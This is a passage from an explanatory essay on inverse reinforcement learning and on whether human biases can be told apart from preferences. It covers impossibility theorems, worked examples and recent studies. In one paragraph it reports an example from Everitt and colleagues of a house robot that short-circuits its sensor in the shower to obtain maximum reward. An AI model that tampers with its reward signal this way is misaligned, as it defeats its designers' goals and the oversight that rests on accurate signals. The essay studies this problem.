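In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the paths without any background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences (for instance, that Alice likes the second donut shop better) ranked above temptation, both in people's explanations and in the model's results. This may be because, as the table above shows, temptation explains the paths only if the café's value falls within a limited range, and a Bayesian observer assigns a lower probability to an explanation that needs such a coincidence.

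Finally, 50 people saw the three trips and said which place the person preferred. Of these, 54% (±7 points) chose the café, and the model gave it a 59% probability. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that the model matches people's judgments, because the margin includes an even split and the two figures measure different things. If every judge had been 59% sure of the café and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the café. The experiment does count against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever they choose most often, since a large majority should then have picked the donuts.

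Even perfect agreement would show only that the model attributes motives the way people do, and people may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues called finding a better standard than human judgement a priority for further work.

### Two systems with different wants

For Evans and colleagues, what a person really wants is the reward function before discounting. That is a choice on the modeller's part, since the person at the door of the donut shop might see things differently. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, makes the choice explicit by giving a person two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, system 2 is slow and deliberate, and overriding system 1 takes effort. The person picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

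$$r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big]$$

where $a^*$ is the option that system 1 likes best and $\psi$ is the cost of self-control.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. The donut is then worth −1 overall and the kale $1 - \psi$, so the dieter takes the kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2. When the choice is for tomorrow, system 1 discounts more heavily than system 2, which weakens the temptation. If system 1 values tomorrow's rewards at half as much as today's and system 2 at nine-tenths as much, the limit rises to 3.6. A dieter with $\psi = 3$ therefore chooses the donut for today but the kale for tomorrow.

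In the model, this dieter would be better off if there were no donuts, because kale is worth 1 to them on its own but −2 when they have to resist a donut to eat it. Standard IRL would conclude from today's choice that the dieter likes donuts, and an assistant relying on it might buy more. Peysakhovich found that standard IRL can recommend interventions that make such people worse off, and adapted an IRL algorithm to recover system 2's goals instead. All of this assumes that system 2's wants are the true ones, which snack choices can't establish.

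### What economists assume

Economists have worked since the 1980s on a version of this problem called *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options and each choice affects what they face next. The aim is to recover both preferences and beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that even perfect knowledge of a person's policy reveals only the differences between the values of the actions in each state.

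A policy has far fewer free numbers than the preferences and beliefs we want to infer from it. With ten states and three actions, a policy has 20 free numbers, two probabilities for each state. A reward for every action in every state takes 30 numbers, the person's beliefs about where each action leads take another 270, and the discount factor adds one more.

Economists close the gap with assumptions. They often take the discount factor as known, and they commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the researcher can estimate those beliefs from what happened. They can also fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In a study of serial-fiction readers that Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor action is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. In the ten-state example, fixing one reward in each state leaves 20 unknown rewards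 and 20 known numbers, and the solution is unique.

Even uniquely determined rewards will be wrong if the anchor is wrong, although the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the student who waits for 73% of papers, this makes waiting worth −0.31 and starting now −1.31. A Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$ and these rewards will wait for exactly 73% of papers. The same method reproduces any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability, and we learn nothing from it about what the person wants.

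Rational expectations is the assumption that causes problems for studying biases. It fixes the student's $g$ at the true 0.5, so $L$ has to be 6, which is the error we started with. Newer *model-free* methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating the transition probabilities, make the same assumption implicitly.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let them infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, though they still had to restrict the form of those beliefs. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the servers play less than optimally.

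Some studies infer a reward function and a cognitive limit together. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) modelled people for whom attention takes effort, and inferred both that effort and their preferences from YouTube comments. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether they fall short because they cannot optimise or because they hold false beliefs. The conventional assumptions can be good enough for prediction. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model, estimated on the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

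### People who learn from their mistakes

False beliefs can also concern how the world works, as when someone steering a boat expects it to turn as sharply as a car. They start every turn too late, and an observer who assumes their beliefs are accurate may conclude that they like being close to the bank. If the observer also infers how sharply the person thinks the boat turns, they can explain the same steering as that of someone who wants to stay in mid-river but misjudges the boat. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied how to infer such beliefs.

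But a person with a new boat will usually get better at steering it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that the methods of Reddy and of Evans and colleagues both assume that a person's policy stays fixed. They ask what an observer can infer about someone who makes fewer mistakes over time, when the observer sees only the person's actions and not the rewards the person sees.

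One way to describe a learner's improvement is by its *regret*, the total reward it has lost by not always taking the best action. A *no-regret* learner's regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices, so its average regret per choice approaches zero. If the regret is 10 points after 100 choices and 100 points after 10,000, the average has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

An observer can easily learn what such a person likes best by guessing, each time, that the person's last action was the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who followed these guesses would lose at most 1 point more in total than the person did.

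Everything else about the person's preferences may stay hidden. Suppose a diner orders noodles every night. The diner may love noodles and dislike everything else on the menu, or may like all the dishes equally and have settled on one. In both cases the diner behaves identically and has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method for estimating how much a no-regret learner values each option can guarantee that its average error shrinks to zero.

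Mistakes help an observer infer preferences if they have the right form. The other learner in the paper makes Boltzmann choices from an estimate of the rewards that gradually approaches the truth, so the observer can infer the values from how often it makes each choice. For example, if a film viewer with $\beta = 1$ has picked thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, the observer takes the logarithm of each frequency and subtracts the average of the three logarithms, which gives values of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88.

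The viewer's early choices distort these frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as the number of choices grows. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. A hundred times as many choices would then cut the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. The guarantee holds only after the viewer has tried every genre, and it is weak for genres they rarely pick. The observer must also know $\beta$. The claim that some method can guarantee a good match to the learner's eventual choice probabilities remains a conjecture.

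All of this concerns errors that fade. A student who stays overconfident would still mislead the observer, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the study of learners with such lasting limits to future work.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

Errors can also come and go within a single task. People in the gem-collecting game looked further ahead when a problem required it, so a single search depth would have described them badly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer a reward function together with a planning depth that varies from moment to moment. Evans and colleagues could go through a grid of possible people one at a time. Kim and colleagues use neural networks because that approach is infeasible for a simulated street in which 113 numbers describe each moment.

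They start from *adversarial IRL*, a method in which a policy and a discriminator train against each other. The policy produces moves, and the discriminator tries to tell them from the person's own. It gives a move $a$ in state $s$ the probability

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

of being the person's, where $r$ is the learned reward function. The policy then trains to earn more of this reward, which makes its moves harder to tell apart from the person's, and the cycle repeats. The standard version assumes that the person plans over the whole future.

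Kim and colleagues replace the single policy with several that differ in planning depth. In the pedestrian task the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. All the policies share one reward function, so the model can't explain a difference in behaviour between depths by a difference in wants. A policy of depth $h$ trains on the rewards it collects over the next $h$ steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

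Here $\gamma = 0.99$ is an ordinary discount factor. Beyond $h$ steps, the policy relies on a separate network, called a *critic*, to estimate the reward still to come.

Once the reward and the policies have settled, Kim and colleagues freeze them and train a *router*. This network looks at the current state and gives each depth a probability $p(h \mid s)$. The model's prediction is the weighted mixture

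$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Suppose a car is close, and a shallow policy would wait with probability 0.40 and a deep one with probability 0.24. If the router gives the shallow policy a weight of 0.75, the model predicts waiting with probability 0.36. The router learns the weights that make the person's recorded actions most probable, without data on anyone's depth.

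Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in two tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a simulated road, with points for progress and speed and penalties for being hit. In the other, 47 people drove on a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car before their fuel ran out. The test used road layouts and traffic scenarios that the models had not seen in training. Accuracy is the share of moments at which the model's most probable action was the one the person took:

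| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| A single depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Direct imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full method beat standard adversarial IRL by 9.8 points for pedestrians and 8.9 for drivers. For pedestrians, most of the gain came from using a single, shorter planning depth. For drivers, the largest part came from letting the mixture change with the state. Model size does not explain the gain from this change, because the model with a mixture fixed within each episode has the same policies and as many parameters.

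The learned reward also differs from participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten kinds by position on the road and closeness of cars. The reward favoured walking forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they walked in six. A model that separates wants from planning should be able to capture this difference, since a pedestrian who waits for a truck to pass does not want to stand at the kerb. However, the policies also received some of the task's own rewards at the end of an episode, such as a penalty for a collision, so the model did not have to infer every goal from behaviour.

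### Is the inferred depth real?

Better prediction is weak evidence that people's planning depth changes the way the router's weights do. Direct imitation, which trains a network to predict the action from the state without using a reward or a planning depth, predicted both groups better than the full method. A simple rule about time to collision also predicted drivers better. The gains over standard adversarial IRL show that its assumption of unlimited foresight fits these people badly, but not that depth is the right replacement. A router that switched between four policies with different levels of caution might have done just as well, and the main comparison included no such model with a learned reward.

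The "depth" $h$ in this model also differs from how many moves ahead a person thinks. A short-sighted pedestrian ignores a truck that will arrive in five seconds, but the two-step policy does not, because its critic estimates the value of everything after the second step. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfect critic, the training signal would on average be the same at every depth. Depth matters because critics that learn from limited experience are imperfect, and $h$ sets how far the training relies on them.

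Kim and colleagues tested parameter recovery for the router by training new routers on behaviour simulated with the fitted models. The new routers recovered the change in depth near a vehicle well for pedestrians, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the true and recovered values, and fairly well for drivers. They recovered how much depth varies overall less well. When the simulated pedestrians' depth did not depend on the state, the new routers still showed more than half as much variation as they did for the original simulations.

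Like any parameter recovery test, this is a best case, because the simulated people used the model's own policies. Kim and colleagues note that someone whose depth never changes but who chooses more erratically near cars could also appear to change depth. The results for drivers are also unstable, since estimates of how much each driver's depth shifts near another car correlated at only about 0.2 across repeated training runs on the same data.

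Near a vehicle, the inferred depth fell for pedestrians and rose for drivers. Both changes could be real, since a pedestrian beside a car has little time to think and a driver approaching one has to plan a way around it. But a change in either direction could be explained, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the router measures foresight.

Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy and report that it correlates with some questionnaire scores. They also propose testing it more directly by deliberately changing a person's foresight, for example with time pressure. If the inferred depth fell when people had less time to think, while the inferred reward stayed the same, it would be much harder to dismiss the depth as a convenient way of fitting the data.

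## Why can behaviour alone not tell a bias from a preference?

Kim and colleagues could not rule out that their pedestrians became more cautious near cars while looking just as far ahead. More recordings of the same kind would probably not have settled the question. In a 2015 essay, Christiano considered this sort of problem with no limit on data. The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find some reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

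In most of machine learning, the better model is the one that predicts better. Here the table already predicts perfectly, and every explanation that reproduces it is equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to decide which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone was looking for. Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but that it was more likely to reveal that the question was badly defined.

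In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, another version of their Occam's razor paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this worry as theorems. Like Christiano, they generously assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and so has nothing more to learn from watching.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The setting has finitely many states and actions. A reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a policy gives the one action the person always takes in each state. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

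To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Then $p$ returns $\pi$ for $R$.

So a complete record of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function. It does rule out the planners that would not produce this behaviour under any reward function. It also rules out most *combinations* of planner and reward function, which is why Evans and colleagues could narrow down Alice's preferences by considering only six types of planner, none of which chose actions to minimise reward. Armstrong and Mindermann do not criticise this restriction, since nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without restricting the planners somehow.

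This ambiguity is worse than the one that IRL researchers usually worry about, which remains even if the observer knows that the person is a Boltzmann planner, how the world works and how the person discounts the future. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the observer can still add any amount that depends on the state to the reward and fit the same behaviour, provided they subtract the discounted amount expected in the next state. In a one-off choice, this means adding the same number to both options, so the difference in reward between them, which is what an assistant needs, doesn't change. If the planner is unknown, that difference can have any size and either sign.

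### Five explanations of one student

Take the student again, but now suppose that there is only one state, six weeks before the deadline, and that the student always waits. Divided by 10 to fit between −1 and 1, the earlier values are 0.9 for starting now and 0.6 for waiting at the true odds, and 1.0 and 1.1 in the overconfident student's eyes. Here are five decompositions of this policy:

| Planner | Reward for starting | Reward for waiting |
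|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "wait" whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the higher immediate reward | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower immediate reward | 0 | −1 |
| Overconfident: misjudges the odds, then picks the higher | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overconfident, with the sign reversed | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Most people would accept only the overconfident student as an explanation. The top three are *degenerate*: one can build them for any policy at all, without knowing anything about the person beyond the policy itself. The indifferent student wants nothing and waits anyway. The greedy student has a reward function that pays 1 for whatever they were going to do and 0 for everything else:

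$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This student never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy student wants to start, and makes a mistake every time.

The anti-greedy pair comes from the greedy pair by a trick that works on any decomposition. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that $-p$ does with a reward function whatever $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

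$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and reversing both signs leaves the behaviour alone. Applied to the overconfident student, this gives a rather strange person, who would hate to hand the paper in, aims for the outcome they least want, and misjudges the odds so badly that they end up with the option they like better.

Current statistical practice uses a counterpart of the greedy pair, the reward function made of log-probabilities, which reproduced the behaviour of the student who waits for 73% of papers. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes it as a particularly simple representative of all the reward functions that fit. Researchers can conveniently start a calculation from it, then add constraints to pick out the reward function they are after. That such a simple function is only a starting point suggests that the simplest explanation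 of behaviour may not be the right one.

### How badly could an assistant do?

A false reward function does harm when somebody acts on it. Suppose an assistant has watched the student and now makes the choice for them. The assistant's regret is how much worse its choice is than the best available one, measured by the student's true reward function.

If starting is really worth 1 and waiting −1, an assistant that waits has a regret of 2, the maximum possible. If the rewards are reversed, an assistant that starts has a regret of 2. An assistant that tosses a coin earns 0 on average in either case, and the best choice earns 1, so its regret is 1, which is the lowest any strategy can guarantee.

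Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version: in any environment, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. To see why, let $M$ be the most that any policy can earn under a reward function $R$ and $m$ the least, and choose $R$ to make the difference $M - m$ as large as possible. That difference is the largest possible regret. Now let the assistant's policy earn $v$. Under $R$ its regret is $M - v$. Under $-R$ the best policy earns $-m$ and the assistant earns $-v$, so its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to a fixed total:

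$$(M - v) + (v - m) = M - m$$

At least one of them is therefore half the total or more. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so watching the person cannot rule out either $R$ or $-R$. Even knowing the person's whole policy therefore gives an observer no better guarantee than having never observed them.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, either the shower reading or the reading for baking cakes could be the false one. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that an unrestricted planner has the same role as an unrestricted fault, and thought that adapting the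 theorem had taken little work. The reviewer advised them to emphasise the argument about simplicity, which was new.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. Someone who thinks it absurd that the student secretly hates handing in papers can ignore $-R$ and expect to do much better than a coin toss. That assumption is consistent with the theorem, but they cannot have learned it from the student's behaviour.

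Another reviewer objected on practical grounds that everyone already knew reward functions are ambiguous, and that existing methods perform close enough to the expert anyway. The objection has some merit. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It hardly matters for choosing a route whether travellers' small inconsistencies are errors or tastes, but it matters a lot when the aim is to do better than the person.

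### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Many impossibility results have this form, where nobody can predict anything if every hypothesis that fits the data counts equally. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. We might expect it to give little weight to the hypothesis that a student tries to do the opposite of what they want.

Two sets of preferences can predict exactly the same behaviour, yet a machine that maximises one will do very different things from a machine that maximises the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity requires, so only Occam's razor counts against the second theory. But choosing the wrong theory there would matter little, because both predict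 every eclipse correctly. A comment under the post gives an example of the problem with preferences. An assistant might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to, and help them cut down. It might also infer that the same person's failure to take heroin is a mistake, since people who try heroin tend to behave as though they want more of it.

To make "simple" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. They require the language to be reasonable, which means that a handful of basic operations are short to write in it. There must be some number of bits $C$ that is enough for each of the following:

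- joining a planner and a reward function into a pair
- writing the greedy planner, or the reward function that is zero everywhere
- turning a program for the policy into the indifferent planner, or into the reward function $R_\pi$
- putting minus signs in front of a planner and its reward function

Write $K$ for complexity, $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner and $p_g$ for the greedy one. Adding up the costs gives

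$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + 3C$$
$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + 3C$$
$$K(-p_g, -R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + 4C$$

For the greedy pair, for instance, the planner takes $C$ bits to write down, the reward function takes $K(\pi) + C$, and joining them takes another $C$. If a person's policy takes a billion bits to write down and $C$ is 1,000, all three degenerate pairs are within 4,000 bits of the policy's length. No decomposition can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function generates the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation of this behaviour can be.

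The razor also fails to separate a sensible decomposition from its negative. Their lengths differ by at most $C$, and it isn't obvious which is shorter. An engineer designing a control system will often write down costs for it to minimise, where someone else would write down rewards for it to maximise. Both programs are natural and produce the same behaviour. But an observer who reads the engineer's program and mistakes the costs for rewards has found $(-p, -R)$, and will conclude that the system's goal is everything its designer was trying to avoid.

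### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results so far do not depend on any facts about people. In a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, and a decomposition and its negative are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the decomposition people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a search for the simplest explanation would miss it.

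Their argument for it concerns how much a decomposition tells us about errors. For any pair, define the shortfall in state $s$ as the reward for what the person does there minus the highest immediate reward on offer:

$$B(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a)$$

The shortfall is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair. The overconfident student has a shortfall of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. A real person's shortfall would form an intricate pattern, because it would reflect every bias they have and every occasion on which they give up something now for a longer plan. An endorsed decomposition must contain enough information to generate this pattern as well as the behaviour. If describing the pattern to someone who already has the policy takes more than $5C$ extra bits, the endorsed decomposition is more complex than all three degenerate pairs.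 This implication is a theorem, but there is no proof that the pattern takes that many bits.

The NeurIPS reviewer who had noticed the overlap with Everitt and colleagues objected to this step, saying that the assumption was strong, that the paper did not justify it, and that the factor of 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. $C$ could also be large, because one number has to cover all the basic operations, and Armstrong and Mindermann gave no upper limit for it. The assumption is easy to believe if $C$ is 1,000 bits. It then means that nobody could describe a person's errors in about a hundred words of plain text to a reader who already knew everything the person would ever do. It is less obvious if $C$ is a million bits, because then the description must not fit into a fairly long book. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading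 the reply.

The conjecture could be false if people really do work by running something like a planner on something like a reward function. The shortest program for their behaviour might then do the same. Each degenerate pair has to contain a program for the policy, so each would contain the endorsed decomposition plus some extra code, and would be slightly longer. The theorems don't rule this out. It would mean that a short procedure could extract a person's errors from their policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, but nobody has ever had a complete human policy to try one on. Even then, simplicity would barely help to choose between the endorsed decomposition and its negative, because their programs differ by only a few minus signs.

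The measure of simplicity can be changed to favour the endorsed decomposition, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For example, the decomposition would be very short in a language with a single symbol for "what this person wants". But the designer would already have to know what the person wants in order to choose that language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. These seem to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find out which one gets the reward. They don't penalise the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward function and just runs the policy. If planners can read the program that computes the reward, the greedy pair also avoids the penalty, because its planner can find the policy inside that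 program and run it once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would allow the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's would allow the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

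### One agent with two buttons

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose behaviour has several believable explanations, unlike degenerate decompositions, which nobody would believe. The agent, H, can press one of two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0 repeatedly. Whenever an outside observer flips a switch, X, H changes to the other button. After a fixed number of turns, it shuts down. This is H's complete algorithm, so there is nothing more to learn about how it behaves.

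H might want to press B0, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It might want to press B1, in which case X frees it to do so, like being released from a tiresome social obligation. Or X might change which button H enjoys pressing, so that H always does what it wants.

Suppose H runs for ten turns, gets one point for each press it wants, and we control the switch:

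| What H wants | Never flip X | Flip X after six turns | Flip X at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press B0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| To press B1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| To press whichever button X selects | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Depending on which explanation is right, somebody who wanted to help H would have to leave X alone, flip it immediately or ignore it, but H behaves the same way under all of them. People have their own versions of X, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising as an example. A system that shows people such adverts and then sees them buy the products could equally well conclude that they really like the products or that it has overridden what they like.

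Knowing the whole algorithm did not help with H, but it seems to help in another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and call because, judging by the cards, she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing a big pot, and call because, judging by his confidence, she will probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

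Suppose we could read Alice's program and found a line that estimates her chances from a variable called "cards" and calls when they are above a half. We could conclude that she was after the money only if "cards" stood for the cards, and nothing in a brain is labelled. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into a choice of action, then erased the labels. The two boxes have equivalent positions in the diagram, so someone restoring the labels could easily swap them.

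### Counting the missing information

A person's preferences and biases together determine what they will do, but different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Preferences and biases therefore contain more information than behaviour does, and the missing information has to come from another source.

Suppose that the student's reward for each of the two actions can be only −1, 0 or 1, which gives 9 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each reward function, so there are $2^9 = 512$ planners and 9 × 512 = 4,608 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Identifying one pair takes about 12.2 bits of information. Learning the student's entire policy, which is "wait", excludes half of the pairs and so supplies 1 bit. In the 2,304 pairs that remain, each of the 9 reward functions appears with 256 planners. If we considered all the pairs equally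 likely beforehand, the 9 reward functions therefore remain equally likely after we learn the policy.

A larger policy provides more bits of information, but the number of possible pairs of planner and reward function grows much faster. With two states, the student has 4 possible policies and the number of reward functions rises to 81, so there are $4^{81}$ possible planners.

This version of the argument is easier to follow than the one about program lengths, but it shows less. It establishes that behaviour alone does not determine which explanation is correct. Favouring short programs is one way we might choose between explanations, and the conjecture was about whether it would pick the correct one. An explanation that specifies more than the behaviour need not take a longer program. A physical theory also predicts the results of experiments that nobody has done, and it may still be the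 shortest description of the existing results.

### But people do this every day

The obvious objection is that this argument proves too much. When a friend misses another deadline, we can tell that they did not want to miss it. Other people generally agree, and so does the friend. If behaviour gives no information about what people want, how can we tell?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people tell biases from preferences by bringing many assumptions to the behaviour they observe, and that people share roughly the same assumptions. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning anything that lets an observer prefer one decomposition to another when both produce the same policy. Because both decompositions also predict the same observations, the assumption cannot come from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Here, the "is" is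 what a person does, and the "ought" is the reward function that an assistant should pursue.

Philosophers studied a similar problem in the 1970s, called *radical interpretation*. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the two main versions. David Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson started from only the facts about behaviour. Davidson held that nobody could interpret anyone without a *principle of charity*, which *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) explains as choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker agree with us as far as possible. In the terms used here, charity is a normative assumption. It excludes the anti-greedy student, because a person who reliably does the opposite of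 what they want would be very unlike us.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative". The contestant says N, O, A, then swears, calls themselves an idiot, goes red and looks at the floor. By the theorems, we can't infer anything about what the contestant wants from this behaviour alone. They may have wanted to say those letters, swear and blush. If we assume that embarrassment means someone failed to get what they wanted, we can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly and made a mistake. The assumption applies to far more than spelling bees, and once we make it, Occam's razor becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that embarrassment means much the same thing each time than that it means something new on every occasion.

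Embarrassment has to count only as evidence about the reward function. A machine that assumed people want to avoid embarrassment itself might keep them away from spelling bees, or find a way to stop them blushing. Labelling every blush by hand would be safer but would take far too long. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a small set of assumptions that generalise well, and think it promising that people mostly agree about which actions are irrational.

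A machine can't learn these assumptions just by watching people judge one another, because judging is also behaviour and the theorem applies to it too. If observation alone could reveal how people interpret each other, a machine could use the result to interpret people, and the original problem would be solved. Adding everything that people have ever written doesn't solve it either, although *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the theorem as one about learning the reward function and the behavioural model from a single stream of data, which might suggest that a second stream would be enough. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that writing is also something people do, and that one of the simplest explanations of it is that everyone is always rational and says whatever serves their purposes. We already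 read a dishonest politician's speech this way. A machine that read all of psychology this way would learn what psychologists write, but not whether people have the biases they describe.

Programmers supply normative assumptions all the time, usually without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a clickbait filter that removes an article the programmer thinks is fine. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it. In doing so, they add their own value judgement, which doesn't follow from any fact about the readers' clicks. The filter improves because most readers happen to share that judgement.

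Nobody knows how many such judgements a machine would need. Armstrong describes a hopeful possibility and a gloomy one. In the hopeful one, a few labelled examples give the machine a rough idea of what a bias is, and it can then interpret writing on psychology as the writers intended and learn the rest from that. In the gloomy one, the categories overlap, and anchoring, for instance, is more like an ordinary preference than like hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain may well use the same mechanisms for some biases and some preferences, as it seems to when disgust is part of moral judgements about purity. A machine that had learned from examples would then classify familiar cases correctly but get new ones wrong, and each correction would improve it only slightly. More intelligence would not help, because people also disagree about which of those new cases are biases.

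## What if the assumed bias is wrong, and can it be learned instead?

IRL needs an assumption about how people plan, and no such assumption will be exactly right. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discussed this problem in a 2017 essay, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*. Shah and colleagues cite it for the warning that a method designed around one kind of error can perform arbitrarily badly when the person makes a different kind.

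Correcting for a bias that a person doesn't have can do as much harm as missing one that they do have. Suppose a student knows the true odds, values two free weeks at 6 points, and so waits for 73% of papers. An observer who has read about the planning fallacy assumes that the student is overconfident, with $g = 0.1$, and infers that $L = 2$. An assistant that planned with this reward function would value starting now at 9 and waiting at 6, so it would tell the student to start, even though waiting is worth 10 to this student.

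That observer was badly wrong about $g$. A more careful observer might be only slightly wrong. Would the inferred reward function then be only slightly wrong too?

### Small errors in the planner

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, using a reward function that depends on a list of unknown numbers, $w$. They measured the error in the assumed planner by its *KL divergence* from the person's real one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only when they are the same.

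Their first theorem is a discouraging result about tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed planner, any record of choices and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that tolerance of the planner's in every state and for every reward function. Each recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the $w$ inferred for this person is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

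For example, suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1 and prefers low settings. The observer assumes Boltzmann choice, and the person departs from it only by overvaluing a sliver near 1 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. Each setting in the sliver is a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann model predicts, but the person still lands there only about once in 1,700 choices, so their planner is almost identical to the Boltzmann planner. If the observer's only recorded choice is in the sliver, however, they will conclude that the person likes high settings.

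Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person has to be biased at exactly the actions in the record and must almost never choose the settings right beside them. Their second theorem excludes such people:

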